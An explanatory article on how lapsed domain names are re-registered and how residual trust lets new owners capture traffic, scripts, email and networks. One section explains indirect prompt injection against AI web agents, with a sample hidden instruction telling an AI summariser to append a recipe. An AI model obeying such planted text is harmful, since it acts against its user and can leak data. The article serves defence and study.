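# Expired domains as a security risk for automated web agents, and domain reputation models as a defence

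## How domain names expire and are registered again

An expired domain is an internet name, such as example.com, that its holder has stopped paying for. After some weeks the name goes back on sale, and the next buyer receives any traffic still sent there, including visitors following old links, email and requests from software. This has long been a hazard for people browsing the web, and it now also affects automated agents, which are programs, usually built on language models, that fetch web pages and act on them without a person checking each step. An agent may contact a domain because it was safe last year, even though it now has a different holder. One defence is a domain reputation model, which uses a domain's history, infrastructure and content to estimate how likely it is to be malicious.

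Computers on the internet reach one another by numerical address, and the domain name system (DNS) translates names into those addresses. When someone opens example.com, the browser sends the name to a resolver, a server usually run by an internet provider or an employer. The resolver queries the .com servers to find which machines keep the records for example.com, then queries one of those machines for the address. That address does not show who holds the name or whether someone else held it a month ago.

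The holder of a domain name is its registrant. The registrar is the company that sells the name, such as GoDaddy, and the registry is the body that runs the domain ending, as Verisign does for .com. *Echoes of the Past* (Muzammil, Ansari and colleagues) divides endings into two main groups. ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates the internet's naming system, oversees generic endings such as .com, .org and .net, while national authorities set the rules for country-code endings such as .uk and .de.

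Registrants rent domain names for terms of one to ten years rather than owning them. ICANN's *Part V*, a guide to renewals, warns registrants that ICANN has no authority to return an expired name to them.

### From expiry to release

ICANN's *Expired Registration Recovery Policy* requires registrars to write to the registrant of a generic domain name about a month before it expires and again about a week before. If nobody renews the name, the registrar must send another notice within five days after expiry. If the registrant's contact address is on the expiring domain, mail to it may stop when the domain stops working, so ICANN recommends that registrars advise customers to give a second address on a different domain.

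When a domain name reaches its expiry date, the registry renews it for a year and gives the registrar up to 45 days to cancel the renewal without owing the fee (Lauinger, Onarlioglu and colleagues, 2016, *WHOIS Lost in Translation*). This auto-renew grace period gives the registrar time to see whether the customer will pay. Muzammil and colleagues put its common length at 30 to 45 days. Registrars need not give their customers this time, however, and ICANN allows a registrar to delete a name as soon as it expires.

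The website may keep working during the grace period, because ICANN's policy requires the registrar to disable the domain name only for the last eight days in which the registrant can still renew. A site can therefore run normally for five weeks after its registration lapses before it stops working.

Once the registrar deletes the name, a 30-day redemption period begins. During this period the registry keeps the name out of the DNS, so its website and email stop working. Only the former registrant can restore it, through the same registrar and often for a higher fee. The name then enters a five-day "pending delete" period, when nobody can restore it. After that, according to ICANN's *FAQs for Registrants* (2018), the first person to request the name can register it.

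| Stage | Usual length in generic endings | Does the name work? | Who can get it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-renew grace | 30 to 45 days | Often, until the last eight days | The former registrant, or the winner of an auction |
| Redemption | 30 days | No | The former registrant |
| Pending delete | 5 days | No | Nobody |
| Release | No limit | Once someone registers it | Anyone |

With the full 45 days of grace, the waits add up to 80 days, so a name that expired on 1 March would become available on 20 May. If the registrar deleted it on the day it expired, the wait would be only 35 days. Lauinger and colleagues tracked 7.4 million names in 2015 and 2016 and found enough variation to call the idea of a fixed delay a misconception.

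Country-code registries write their own rules. For .uk, the three stages currently last 30, 60 and 5 days. The UK Domain, a public website of the registry Nominet, describes a daily "drop list" with the exact date and time at which each lapsed name will become available. Nominet's *UK Registry-Registrar Lifecycle Policy* (2026) moves .uk to the generic pattern of 45, 30 and 5 days on 9 February 2027. Unlike ICANN's rules, the policy does not require registrars to stop a lapsed name from working during the grace period, so an owner who forgot to renew may notice nothing wrong until the registrar has deleted the name.

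*Cancelling your domain name*, by the .nl registry SIDN, explains that cancelling a name under this Dutch country-code ending takes effect at once, and that only the former holder can register the name for the next 40 days. Some other country-code endings may have no redemption period, according to *Drop Something?* (2026), a study of re-registered names by the network security company Infoblox.

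### Dropcatching and auctions

Dropcatching means registering an expired name as soon as the registry releases it, usually through a specialised service. A customer places a backorder, which asks the service to register a particular name if it becomes available. Around the expected release time, the service sends the registry a large number of registration requests, nearly all of which fail because the name is not free yet or a competitor already has it. If the service gets a name that several customers backordered, they typically bid against one another in a private auction. Backorders can cost two to ten times as much as an ordinary registration.

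Buyers compete for deleted .com names every day in a window that opens at 2 pm US Eastern Time and lasts about an hour. In *From Deletion to Re-Registration in Zero Seconds*, Lauinger, Buyukkayhan and colleagues (2018) followed 4.6 million .com names through this window over eight weeks in early 2018. They found that the registry deletes names roughly in the order in which their records last changed, and used this to estimate the earliest second at which each name could have been registered again. Buyers took 9.5% of the deleted names with a delay of zero seconds, and the share rose to only 11.2% by the end of the day.

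Most expired names are not registered again on the first day they are available, and many stay unregistered for a long time. In the 2016 study, about 20% of expired .com names were registered again within 300 days.

Some expired names never reach the drop because the registrar, which still controls them during the auto-renew grace period, can sell them to somebody else. *Game of Registrars* (Lauinger, Chaabane and colleagues, 2017) calls this a pre-release sale. At that time, GoDaddy put its customers' expired names up for auction from the 26th day after expiry. The old registrant could still renew, but otherwise the registrar and the auction platform kept all the proceeds. Ascio, another registrar, gives customers 30 days after expiry to renew a name that is eligible for auction, and offers no redemption period afterwards.

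The two routes leave different traces in the public registration record, which is available through WHOIS or its successor, RDAP. In a pre-release sale, the registration never ends. The registrar replaces the old registrant's details with the new one's but keeps the creation date, so a name registered in 2009 and auctioned last week still shows 2009. Since privacy services often mask the registrant's details, an outsider may see no sign of the sale. Deletion ends the registration, even if someone registers the name again a fraction of a second later. A dropcaught name therefore gets a new creation date and looks new, and only someone who kept older records can tell that it was registered before.

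### How many names come back

In the first half of 2026, Infoblox saw an average of 50,400 previously registered names a day registered again under generic endings, nearly one in five of all new registrations under those endings. Including country-code endings, the average was about 65,000 a day, or about 20% of new registrations. Fifteen generic endings accounted for about 92% of the names registered again under generic endings. The largest contributor was .com, where previously registered names made up 24.5% of new registrations. In .net and .xyz, the share was almost 30%.

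Infoblox keeps a record of every domain it has seen and counts a re-registration when a known name appears with a new creation date. It calls all of these "dropcatch" domains. This is broader than the usual meaning, because it includes names that stayed unregistered for months as well as those that a service registered within a second of their release.

Infoblox acknowledges gaps in its method. Many country-code registries do not publish creation dates, so the 65,000 figure is less reliable than the 50,400. Names sold in pre-release sales keep their old creation date and are not counted, so more lapsed names change hands than either figure suggests. The method also overcounts, by a smaller amount, because it cannot distinguish a former holder who registers a lost name again from a new owner. Muzammil and colleagues think this is uncommon because registrants have many chances to renew first.

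Infoblox also tried to find out what became of the roughly 50,000 generic names a day, but could not. An investor's parked page and a new owner's unfinished website can look alike from outside. Many buyers have honest motives. SIDN's *Used domain names are valuable* mentions firms in the same line of business as the old holder, start-ups that want the extra traffic, and traders who expect the price to rise. Criminals also buy lapsed names, and security researchers buy some to keep them out of criminals' hands.

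Domain names can lapse when a business closes, the employee who handled renewals leaves, or a merger makes it unclear who is responsible. Infoblox, whose business includes monitoring domain names, lost one of its own after missing a few emails. The new owner wanted $40,000 to return it. Infoblox declined, and the name is still for sale, now at more than $52,000. Infoblox describes this loss in a discussion of names meant only for internal use, which nobody notices are gone at first. Other organisations told the company that they had faced demands of over $100,000 for internal domains they had lost.

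### Automated agents and planted instructions

A language model on its own only produces text. An automated agent is a program that connects such a model to tools. A search tool takes a query and returns a list of titles, web addresses and short extracts. A fetch tool takes an address and returns the content of the page. Many agents can also run commands on a computer or send data elsewhere, for instance by email or web form.

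An agent works in a loop. The program gives the model the user's request and a description of the tools, and the model produces either an answer or a call to one of the tools. If the model calls a tool, the program carries out the call, adds the result to the context (the material from which the model produces its next output) and runs the model again. To find a museum's opening hours, an agent might search, fetch the museum's page and answer from it within seconds, without anyone else looking at the page.

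Agents are vulnerable because their context contains both the user's request and web pages written by strangers. Developers label the source of each part and train models to treat fetched text as information rather than orders, but this separation sometimes fails. In an indirect prompt injection, someone plants instructions in content that an agent will read, and the agent may follow them as if its user had given them.

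Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a page about garden birds. At the bottom of the page, in white text on a white background, the author has written that any AI system summarising the article should finish with a pancake recipe. Human visitors don't see this instruction, but the fetch tool returns it with the rest of the page. If the agent's summary ends with the recipe, the injection has worked.

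An instruction about pancakes is harmless, but the harm a malicious one could do depends largely on the agent's tools. An agent that can only answer questions might mislead its user, while one that can run commands or send data might delete files or leak private documents. The attacker also needs a page that the agent will fetch. Anyone can put a page on a new domain, but an agent may never find it. An expired domain can still have links pointing to it, and is sometimes still on a list of approved sites.

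## Why trust in a name outlasts its owner

Links, bookmarks, software settings and lists of approved sites refer to a service by its domain name, and they stay the same when the name gets a new owner. In *Domain-Z* (2016), Lever, Walls and colleagues introduced the term "residual trust" for the reputation that passes to the new owner with the name. Their definition covers any change of owner, whether through expiry, auction or private sale.

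Trust here can mean a person's belief that a site is honest, but it can also be a line of code. A program trusts a name, in this sense, if it acts on whatever the name's current holder sends back. The danger follows from a short argument:

1. People and programs refer to a service by its domain name.
2. The name can pass to a stranger.
3. Nothing tells those people and programs that it has.
4. The stranger therefore receives what they meant for the old owner, and can reply in the old owner's place.

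A bad reputation can outlast an owner too, which Lever and colleagues call negative residual trust. They registered us-reports.net, an expired name that the security company CrowdStrike had linked to a Chinese military espionage unit. The name had lapsed years earlier, but a government research laboratory in Taiwan was still trying to connect to it every three seconds, presumably from an infected computer. Anyone who knew how the malware communicated could have bought the name and used the infection to get into the laboratory's network.

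### How well the argument holds

Much besides web links depends on domain names. Email addresses contain them, and many services will reset a password for anyone who can read the account holder's email. Lever and colleagues searched the databases of the regional bodies that allocate internet addresses and found hundreds of contact details on expired domains. Anyone who bought one of those domains could have requested a new password and taken over a block of internet addresses. The researchers also inspected about 40,000 add-ons for Mozilla's browser and found 159 expired domains that anyone could have registered. Some of the add-ons had tens of thousands of installations.

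Some programs check more than the domain name. A software updater, for example, may require a digital signature that matches a key it already holds, which a new domain owner cannot produce. This protection works only if people set it up and heed its warnings. The domain debian-multimedia.org once offered unofficial media software for Debian, a version of the Linux operating system. Its owner moved to another name and let the old one lapse, and somebody unknown to the Debian community registered it. Although Debian signs its software, its maintainers asked users to delete the old address by hand because some might lack the right key or ignore the warning.

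A domain name passes to a stranger only if its owner lets it lapse and the stranger is eligible to register it. Restricted endings such as .gov and .edu limit who is eligible. Owners can also recover a lapsed name during a grace period. In 2015 the makers of GIMP, a free image editor, failed to renew gimp.org, but users reported the outage within days and the project got the name back in time.

The GIMP case also shows that the third premise is too strong. *Domains Do Change Their Spots* (So, Miramirkhani and colleagues, 2022) points out that anyone who depends on a deleted name could learn of the problem from the outage before its release, and switch. But this requires somebody to notice the outage. A program that gets no answer will often try again later, and a name that the registrar auctions during the grace period may never go through the long outage.

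Backup systems can hide an outage as well. Benedictine University in the United States kept its own domain, ben.edu, but some of the servers that answered lookups for it were under another company's domain, bobbroadband.com. When that domain lapsed in 2012, nobody noticed because the university's other servers kept answering. A search-marketing company then bought bobbroadband.com and set it to answer every query with the address of an advertising site. After that, the university's web visitors and email were misdirected whenever a lookup reached a server under that name. The fault was hard to diagnose because it was intermittent.

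Stated more accurately, the third premise is that neither the DNS nor the web has a built-in way to report a change of owner, and that the indirect signs help only those who look for them. The conclusion still follows for everyone who doesn't look. How much a stranger receives depends on how many people and programs keep contacting the name.

### Why HTTPS and key pinning do not help

HTTPS, the encrypted form of web traffic, does not solve the problem, because a server only has to prove that it controls the domain name. An organisation called a certificate authority checks that an applicant controls example.com, for instance by asking for a particular file to appear on the site. It then issues a certificate that ties the name to the applicant's cryptographic key. The new owner of a lapsed name controls it and so passes the check. Let's Encrypt, a free authority, issued certificates to So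 and colleagues for names they had re-registered. HTTPS still keeps eavesdroppers from reading the traffic, but the new owner can read it because they run the server.

Public key pinning could have caught some of these changes. *Public Key Pinning Extension for HTTP* (Evans, 2015) describes how a website could send browsers the fingerprints of certain keys and a period for which to remember them. On later visits, the browser compared those fingerprints with the keys in the site's certificate and in the certificates of the authorities behind it. If none matched, the browser had to end the connection, and the user could not click past the error. A stranger who registered the name would normally have a new key, which could trigger that error.

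The protection would have been patchy even if every site had used it. Evans suggests about 60 days as a reasonable limit on how long browsers remember a fingerprint. A deleted generic name is out of service for at least 35 days before release, so a fingerprint saved on the site's last working day would have at most 25 days left when the name was released. Sites could also pin their certificate authority's key instead of their own, which made it easier to change keys. A new owner who got a certificate from the same authority would then have matched the fingerprint.

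Pinning failed for other reasons. Its designers wanted to stop certificate authorities from issuing certificates to the wrong people, but a site that made a mistake with its keys could lock out its own visitors. In September 2016, a supporter of the idea argued in Qualys' *Is HTTP Public Key Pinning Dead?* (2016) that it was too difficult and dangerous to use. Palmer (2017), in *Intent To Deprecate And Remove*, proposed dropping it from Google's Chrome browser, citing an August 2016 count that found only 375 of the million most popular sites using it. Chrome removed it in version 72, and Firefox later disabled it. By 2022, the open-source project behind Chrome pinned only a small built-in set of domains, according to Stark (2022) in *Changes to Chromium's public key pinning implementation*.

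Palmer also worried about hostile pinning, in which an attacker with a valid certificate pins keys that the real site does not have. Evans lists a domain's previous owner among those who could do this. Someone about to lose a domain could have made returning visitors' browsers reject the next owner, even an honest one. According to So and colleagues, a key mismatch would not have shown whether the cause was an attack, a faulty setup or a legitimate new site.

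Palmer recommended Certificate Transparency instead of pinning. It is a system of public logs in which site owners can look for certificates they never requested. It does little for a lapsed name, because the certificate authority was right to issue the new certificate and the old owner no longer has any claim to the name.

### An experiment with 201 lapsed names

So and colleagues studied what an attacker with little money would receive by registering expired domains. They used passive DNS, a stored record of past lookups, to find names that had been heavily used before they expired but that dropcatching services had not registered. They assumed that if many computers had once looked up a name, some still would.

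They first ran a small trial. They registered ten names with many past lookups, chosen from about 20,000 released on 13 June 2019, and ten names with few. Ten control machines had an internet address but no domain name, so only programs that scan the whole internet would find them. After a week, the names with few past lookups had received about as much web traffic as the control machines. Two of the ten names with many past lookups had received more than twice as much as any machine in the other groups.

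A second trial helped them choose a threshold. They compared lookups before expiry with those in the first two weeks after re-registration, and the later figure was generally about a tenth of the earlier one. Every sampled name with more than a million past lookups still received over 10,000 in those two weeks, so they set the threshold at a million.

The main search ran for a month from 8 August 2019, covered .com, .net, .org, .info and .biz, and found 550 candidates. The researchers discarded 321 that closely resembled other candidates, lost 57 to other buyers and registered the remaining 172. With 29 names from a pilot phase, they had 201 names for $1,464.64, or $7.29 each. They placed a server behind each name that recorded web requests and login attempts and answered every web request with a "page not found" error.

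Between 1 August and 1 December 2019, these servers logged 650.7 million requests from 5.5 million internet addresses, including a great deal of scanning. About 229 million requests used SSH or Telnet, two ways of logging in to a computer remotely, and the researchers found no residual trust among the addresses that sent them.

For web traffic they could separate the two much better, using several tests:

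- They ran 52 control machines with no domain name, and counted any address that contacted one of them as a scanner.
- They hid links in the error page that a person using a browser would never follow, such as links inside invisible elements. Addresses that requested them also counted as scanners.
- They looked for attempts to exploit known software flaws, and checked addresses against public blocklists of spammers and attackers.
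- As evidence of residual trust, they looked for requests for pages that had existed on the old site, which they reconstructed from web archives and their own logs. They also looked for signs that an ordinary browser had run a script on the error page.

Any address that showed a sign of scanning counted as a scanner, even if it also showed evidence of residual trust. Of the addresses that sent web requests, 50.6% (more than 2.6 million) showed residual trust and were still requesting a service that no longer existed. Another 43.6% looked like scanners, and 5.8% fitted neither group.

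Very few of the names accounted for this, with only 7% of the 201 having residual trust in more than 1% of their visiting addresses. The torrent tracker in the table below, a server that helps file sharers find one another, accounts for about 2 million of the 2.6 million addresses. It received about 7 million requests a day until the load brought down the whole experiment, and the researchers kept only one month of its data.

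| What the name used to serve | Web requests | Addresses | Share of addresses showing residual trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software that tracks use of university computer labs | 144 million | 52,000 | 87% |
| Torrent tracker | 138 million | 2.5 million | 79% |
| Vibration feature in Android apps | 23 million | 683,000 | 39% |
| Control server for malware | 55 million | 1.3 million | 28% |
| Sports news site | 13 million | 133,000 | 16% |
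| Gallery of tattoo images | 611,000 | 16,000 | 2% |

The first four rows are services that programs contact automatically. The lab software and the torrent tracker together drew about two-thirds of all the web requests. A developer had written the name into a program years before, and copies of the program kept using it. One of the Android apps had more than 500,000 downloads, according to a site that hosts copies of it, and the people who installed it probably never knew that it contacted this domain.

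Programs were also slow to stop contacting lapsed names. Traffic to the lab software's name and the Android name stayed steady for the whole period, while visits to the sports news site dried up less than a month after re-registration. Another lapsed name had supplied a script to several cryptocurrency blogs. One blog was still loading that script in February 2020, more than six months after the name was bought by the researchers, who could have run their own code in the browser of anyone who read the blog.

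The researchers used archived pages, search results and the requests themselves to identify the former service of 128 of the 201 names with high confidence. Gambling sites accounted for 42 names and crime-related sites for 33, while 60 remained unknown. A handful had answered DNS lookups for other domains. Two of these had belonged to a security company, which used them as sinkholes, servers that defenders set up to receive traffic from infected computers so that it no longer reaches the criminals. Anyone who bought those two names could have tried to take control of the infected computers.

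Dropcatching services had passed over nearly all of this. They look for short names, past popularity and a presence in search engines and web archives, because those qualities attract visitors or raise the resale price. A name that only software uses can be long, ugly and absent from every ranking, and still receive millions of requests a month. Other buyers did take 57 of the 229 distinct candidates, but that would still have left an attacker with plenty.

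The experiment is limited because So and colleagues had no independent record of which visitors were scanners, so they could only check their tests against one another. The blocklists included 80% of the addresses that the other tests flagged, but those tests flagged only 18% of the addresses on the blocklists. The sorting therefore depends heavily on lists that other organisations compiled.

Counting addresses also gives only a rough count of victims. The researchers treat their figure as a minimum because many people can share one address, but a phone or home connection may change address several times in four months, which would inflate the count. The selection method misses important names with few recorded lookups, for example when computers store the answer for a long time before looking the name up again. Because the servers returned only an error page, the study measured the opportunity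 for an attack, not its success. To exploit the lab software, an attacker would first have had to work out what replies it was written to handle.

By the time the researchers finished their analysis, all 201 registrations had lapsed again, and the names were back on sale.

### Attacks that look similar

In account hijacking, an attacker steals the password to the owner's registrar account and points the name somewhere else. The owner is still the rightful registrant and can demand it back. But someone who buys a lapsed name usually holds it legitimately, so the old owner may have no remedy except to offer money for it. Buying a lapsed name can also lead to hijacking, if a registrar account's password can be reset through an email address at that name.

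Lookalike names depend on the visitor making a mistake. The domain googie-anaiytics.com, which appears in the polyfill.io case below, imitates Google Analytics by replacing each "l" with an "i". A careful reader, or a program that compares spellings, can catch this. Checking the spelling doesn't help against a re-registered name, because the name is unchanged.

Dangling DNS records pose a closely related risk. Bachu (2026), in *Dangling DNS*, gives the example of a company that points analytics.mycompany.com at a website on Microsoft's Azure cloud service. The company later deletes the website but forgets to delete the DNS record. An attacker then creates a new Azure site with the old site's name, and visitors to the company's address reach the attacker's site. Bachu warns that AI agents may follow hidden instructions on such a page because it appears under a trusted company name.

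In this case the company kept its domain. Only the cloud address behind it changed hands, and the company can end the attack by deleting one record. The Benedictine University case belongs to both categories. The university still owned ben.edu, but one of its records pointed to the wrong place because somebody else's domain had expired.

### The sale of polyfill.io

An owner can also sell a domain while it is still in use. Polyfill.io supplied code that helped old browsers display modern websites, and hundreds of thousands of sites loaded it automatically. Funnull bought the domain in February 2024. Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects websites, describes Funnull as relatively unknown. Cloudflare saw a risk at once and set up its own copy of the code for sites to use instead.

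By June the code from polyfill.io was sending some mobile visitors to betting and adult sites. It redirected each device only once and stayed inactive if it detected a site administrator, so the behaviour was hard to reproduce. The registrar suspended the domain on 27 June, according to cside's *Web Supply Chain Attack Explained* (2026).

Estimates of the scale differ widely. SecurityWeek reported more than 100,000 affected websites. cside said that number was only the maximum a popular search tool would display, and that a fuller search found over 490,000. cside sells software that monitors such scripts, so it has an interest in a high figure. However, the internet-scanning firm Censys separately counted 384,773 affected hosts in early July 2024. In May 2026, nearly two years after the suspension, 61,593 pages still contained the name.

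The United States sanctioned Funnull in May 2025, mainly for supplying infrastructure to investment scams. The U.S. Treasury's announcement, *Treasury Takes Action Against Major Cyber Scam Facilitator*, adds that the company bought a code repository in 2024 and altered it to redirect visitors to scam and gambling sites. The announcement does not name polyfill.io, but the description matches.

Lever and colleagues' definition and the argument about strangers both apply to the sale of Polyfill.io, but the warning signs were different. The domain did not lapse, so there was no outage or new creation date, and anyone watching for expired domains would have noticed nothing. Key pinning might also have missed the sale, since a seller can hand over the keys with the domain. However, the sale was public, and the developer who had created the service urged websites to remove it four months before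 the attack. With an expired domain, there may be nobody left who knows enough to give such a warning.

### Returning owners and honest buyers

Whether residual trust in a domain is justified depends on who holds the name, not on when the current registration began. If a charity forgets to renew its domain and registers it again on the day of release, the name gets a new creation date, but the charity still owns it, and people who trusted the site last year have no less reason to trust it now.

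The same argument applies to honest buyers, though less obviously. If a bakery registers an accountancy firm's old domain, former clients may keep emailing tax documents to it, and those documents reach a stranger even though the bakery means no harm. The search-marketing company in the Benedictine case may have wanted only advertising income, but Lever and colleagues think it probably had no right to the students' email, even though it owned the domain that diverted it. Residual trust is therefore present whenever a name has a new holder and people or programs still rely on the old holder, even if the new holder never abuses that trust, as many do not.

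A domain's history can also harm honest buyers. In 2013 the makers of *Unstoppable*, a Christian film by the actor Kirk Cameron, bought a domain to promote it, apparently unaware that an earlier owner had used it for spam. Facebook's automatic filter blocked links to the site, and the film's producer and fans accused the company of censorship. The filter's record of past spam was correct, but it could not detect that the spammer no longer owned the domain.

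## What buyers have done with expired domains

Criminals have used expired domains to reach the old sites' visitors, run code on other websites, take over networks and appear trustworthy to security software. Criminals are a minority of buyers, however. Most re-registered domains show advertising, are held for resale or have no visible use.

### What happens to most names

In *Panning for gold.com*, Miramirkhani, Barron and colleagues tracked 28.4 million .com, .net and .org names due for deletion between January and October 2017, checking the registries' lists of active domains daily to see which deleted names had reappeared. Buyers re-registered only about 10%, most of them on the day of release. The re-registered names were 49 months old on average, compared with 32 months for the rest, and were more than three times as likely to have pages in the Internet Archive.

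The researchers then visited 375,537 of the re-registered names, a month after release so that buyers had time to pay and set something up. About 69% were parked, meaning that they showed only advertisements or an offer to sell the name. Another 18% returned an error, and at most 10.4% had real content. The researchers classed 5,905 names, or 1.6%, as malicious, because Google's blocklist included the name or because its page loaded malicious code. (The paper's summary table gives 0.2%, which doesn't fit that count.)

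They also checked a smaller group after a longer wait, looking up 145,087 names on VirusTotal, which collects verdicts from many security scanners, six months after buyers had re-registered them within ten days of release. Of the 3,893 names with a malicious past, 19.9% were still serving malicious content under the new registration. Of the others, 1.2% had turned malicious. A malicious past was therefore a strong warning sign, but few names had one. Those names accounted for only about 775 of the roughly 2,470 malicious ones, so a filter that looked only for bad histories would have missed the other two-thirds.

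Miramirkhani and colleagues also estimate that at least 10% of dropcatching is malicious in intent, which is harder to accept. They identified 812 registrants who had each bought at least one clean name that later turned malicious. They then counted as malicious all 105,112 names those registrants caught in 80 days, out of about 1.06 million caught overall. If a trader had thousands of harmless names and one hacked website, all of the trader's names would count. The researchers removed dropcatching and privacy services from the list, but not ordinary traders, so the true share could be below 10%.

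It is also unclear whether re-registered names are more dangerous than brand-new ones. Infoblox's *Dropcatch Scavengers* (2026) argues that they probably are. Rose and Aaron (2026) told ICANN in *Submission of Interisle research report* that security providers had already blocklisted 10% of all generic domains registered in 2025, about six times the 2017 rate for re-registered names. The two figures cannot settle the question because they come from different years, domain endings and blocklists, and the 2025 figure includes re-registered names as well as new ones.

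### Selling the old site's visitors

A new owner can make money from a domain's remaining visitors without building a website. On a traditional parked page, the owner earns a little whenever someone clicks an advertisement. In zero-click parking, also called direct search, the parking company auctions each visit to advertisers, and the visitor's browser goes straight to the winner's site. The winner may be another advertising network, which sells the visit again.

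Google's policies have made zero-click parking more common. In March 2025 Google began requiring advertisers to opt in before their ads could appear on parked domains, and domain owners' income fell sharply. In February 2026 Google closed its parked-domain programme, according to Domain Name Wire's *ICANN looks into zero click monetization* (2026), and GoDaddy began forwarding visitors from parked names to other sites.

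Estimates of the danger vary widely. Infoblox's *Parked Domains Become Weapons with Direct Search Advertising* (2025) reports that over 90% of visits to parked domains ended at scams, malware, illegal content or unwanted software subscriptions. A few months later, *ICANN Examines Parked Domains and Zero-Click Redirection* (Lloyd, Cheadle and colleagues, 2026) reported some potential for harm in 5.5% of a random sample. A 2014 study had estimated that parked domains delivered malicious content less than 5% of the time.

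The choice of domains probably explains much of the gap. Infoblox describes only one of its tests in detail, which involved more than 1,000 visits to a single misspelling of a large financial institution's name. That domain's owner held nearly 3,000 other lookalike domains and sorted visitors before passing them to a parking company. A random sample would contain few domains like that. Lloyd and colleagues accept that some groups of parked domains are much riskier than average. Domain Name Wire says ICANN used a fairly broad definition of zero-click, which could also have lowered its figure.

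Some domains also show visitors different content depending on how they connect, a practice called cloaking. One Infoblox researcher, trying to report a crime to the FBI, typed ic3.org instead of ic3.gov on a phone and was sent to a fake notice about an expired subscription. A website scanner that visited ic3.org got an ordinary parked page. The misspelt financial domain sent visitors on home connections to advertisers and those on commercial VPNs to a harmless page. If some owners were already cloaking in 2017, Miramirkhani and colleagues' automated browser may have recorded harmful sites as merely parked.

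Neither Infoblox's figure nor ICANN's is specific to expired domains, since many parked names are lookalikes that never belonged to anyone else. Moore and Clayton (2014) did study expired domains, those of failed financial institutions. According to Miramirkhani and colleagues, Moore and Clayton found that some new owners had used the domains to spread malware or manipulate search rankings. A link from a bank's old domain can make another site look more important to a search engine, even if no former customer visits.

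### Running code on other people's websites

The sale of polyfill.io showed that whoever controls a domain that supplies scripts to other websites can interfere with their pages. The browser gives these scripts much the same powers as the site's own code, so they can read what people type or send them to other sites.

In *You Are What You Include*, Nikiforakis, Invernizzi and colleagues (2012) measured how much popular websites depended on outside scripts. They crawled more than 3.3 million pages on the 10,000 most popular sites and found about 8.4 million places where a page loaded a script from elsewhere, drawing on 20,225 different hosts. In *Sandboxing Javascript*, Desmet and Nikiforakis list the use of lapsed domains among four new kinds of attack that loading outside scripts makes possible.

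Such a link can survive for years. Major media websites loaded content from a domain owned by a start-up that sold a marketing service. The domain expired after a larger company bought the start-up, but the sites kept requesting files from it for years and got no answer, apparently without anyone noticing. In February 2026, a group that Infoblox calls Shady Squirrel acquired the domain and began sending the sites' visitors to malware, even though the sites' own pages had not changed.

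Most of Shady Squirrel's domains previously belonged to criminals. When criminals break into a website, they often add a line of code that loads a script from a domain they own. They may later abandon the domain, but the line stays in the hacked page, so the domain's next owner controls what the page loads. A buyer can take over thousands of hacked websites this way without hacking any of them. Infoblox, which names groups that hoard domains after squirrels, describes three that rely mainly on domains abandoned by other criminals.

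| Group | Domains identified | Active since at least | Where visitors may end up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuffy Squirrel | More than 500 | 2020 | Pop-up advertising, much of it for adult sites |
| Shady Squirrel | More than 700 | 2023 | Gambling, fake technical support, malware |
| Swiping Squirrel | More than 3,000 | 2022 | Shopping sites, scams or malware, through advertising brokers |

One of Stuffy Squirrel's domains, magesource.su, had belonged to criminals who stole card details from online shops. Another had served a campaign that infected thousands of websites built with WordPress, a popular publishing program. Stuffy Squirrel uses both to open advertising windows behind the page a visitor is reading, and takes several steps to avoid detection:

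1. Its server checks whether a request matches the exact address that the original attackers left in a hacked page. If not, it returns a clean copy of Raphaël.js, a legitimate drawing library.
2. If the request matches, the server returns the same library with about 1,200 extra characters of code, which run once and then delete themselves from the page.
3. That code contacts a second server, which decides separately whether to deliver advertisements.
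4. The windows open only when the visitor clicks on something, which automated scanners rarely do.

Someone who investigates the domain by typing it into a browser will therefore find nothing wrong.

Shady Squirrel is just as selective and does more harm. By June 2026 it was sending some visitors to a fake technical support service, but only if they used Windows and had arrived from a search engine. The screen filled with warnings to call Microsoft at a number that belonged to the scammers. Call centre staff then persuaded callers to install software that gave the scammers control of the computer.

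Infoblox's researchers planned to trigger the scam, ring the number and record the call. When they tried in July, Shady Squirrel had changed partners, and the page offered them a fake software update containing malware. It came from SocGholish, a criminal group known for such updates. Less than a month earlier, police and security companies had disrupted SocGholish by seizing or cleaning more than 300 servers. Infoblox thinks the group used Shady Squirrel's domains to regain access to tens of thousands of hacked sites within about ten days. It infers this date from a domain that Shady Squirrel registered on 27 June, which Infoblox believes was meant for SocGholish. The first malware it confirmed dates from 10 July.

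Swiping Squirrel is less directly involved in the harm. It sells visits to brokers in zero-click advertising, the same trade that handles parked domains. The visitor may end up on an ordinary shopping site, but one of Infoblox's own visits passed through two brokers and ended at a fake captcha, which pretends to check whether the visitor is human and tricks people into infecting their own computers.

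These cases fit earlier findings about the market for expired domains. Lever and colleagues found that 8.7% of domains on public blocklists were registered again after expiring. In 2017, names with a malicious past were about twice as likely to be bought as other names. The preference weakened for names whose last malicious activity was more than two years old, and Miramirkhani and colleagues suggest that by then there was little left to revive. Criminals were not the only buyers, since security companies such as Infoblox also register these names to find infected computers and hacked sites.

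Shady Squirrel buys expired domains that criminals once used, but it also registers some new names and has acquired a legitimate domain that websites used for cookie-consent notices. It has also inserted its own scripts into several websites, so it may be hacking some of them or paying other people to hack them.

### Taking over accounts and networks

Password-reset emails may reach a domain's new owner, so SIDN advises anyone giving up a domain to first remove its email addresses from every online account. Lever and colleagues found that blocks of internet addresses were exposed in the same way. An attacker may not need to reset a password to take over such a block, because internet providers have accepted control of an email address as proof of identity.

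In the LinkTel incident, an attacker registered the lapsed domain of a company that had stopped trading, then took over IP addresses belonging to the company. To use a block of addresses, a company needs a provider to announce it to the rest of the internet, and the provider often checks the company's claim against the database of the regional body that allocates addresses. The domain let the attacker use an email address listed in that database beside the company's blocks, which presumably convinced a provider that the request was genuine. For several months the attacker sent spam and ran dubious websites from the company's addresses. When the company revived its business and complained, the provider at first refused to act because the company could not disprove the attacker's claim.

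Schlamp, Gustafsson and colleagues (2014), in *The Abandoned Side of the Internet*, asked how many other networks someone could take in this way. They searched the database of RIPE, Europe's regional internet registry, for the domains in contact addresses, and found that 214 of 21,061 had expired. They then grouped the records by the account that maintained them and dropped any group that mentioned more than one domain. This left 65 groups that depended on an expired domain. Those groups held almost 198,000 IP addresses (the equivalent of 773 blocks of 256) and 54 autonomous system numbers, which identify independent networks to one another.

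Most of these networks were still in use. The researchers checked whether anyone had recently updated the database records or announced the addresses, and found activity within the previous three months in 52 of the 65 groups. An attacker could disrupt those networks, but their operators would probably notice. The other 13 groups, which held 73 blocks and seven network numbers, had shown no activity for more than six months. An attacker could have used them for a long time without anyone complaining. Schlamp and colleagues set out to warn the holders by telephone before publishing, because email to an expired domain would not arrive.

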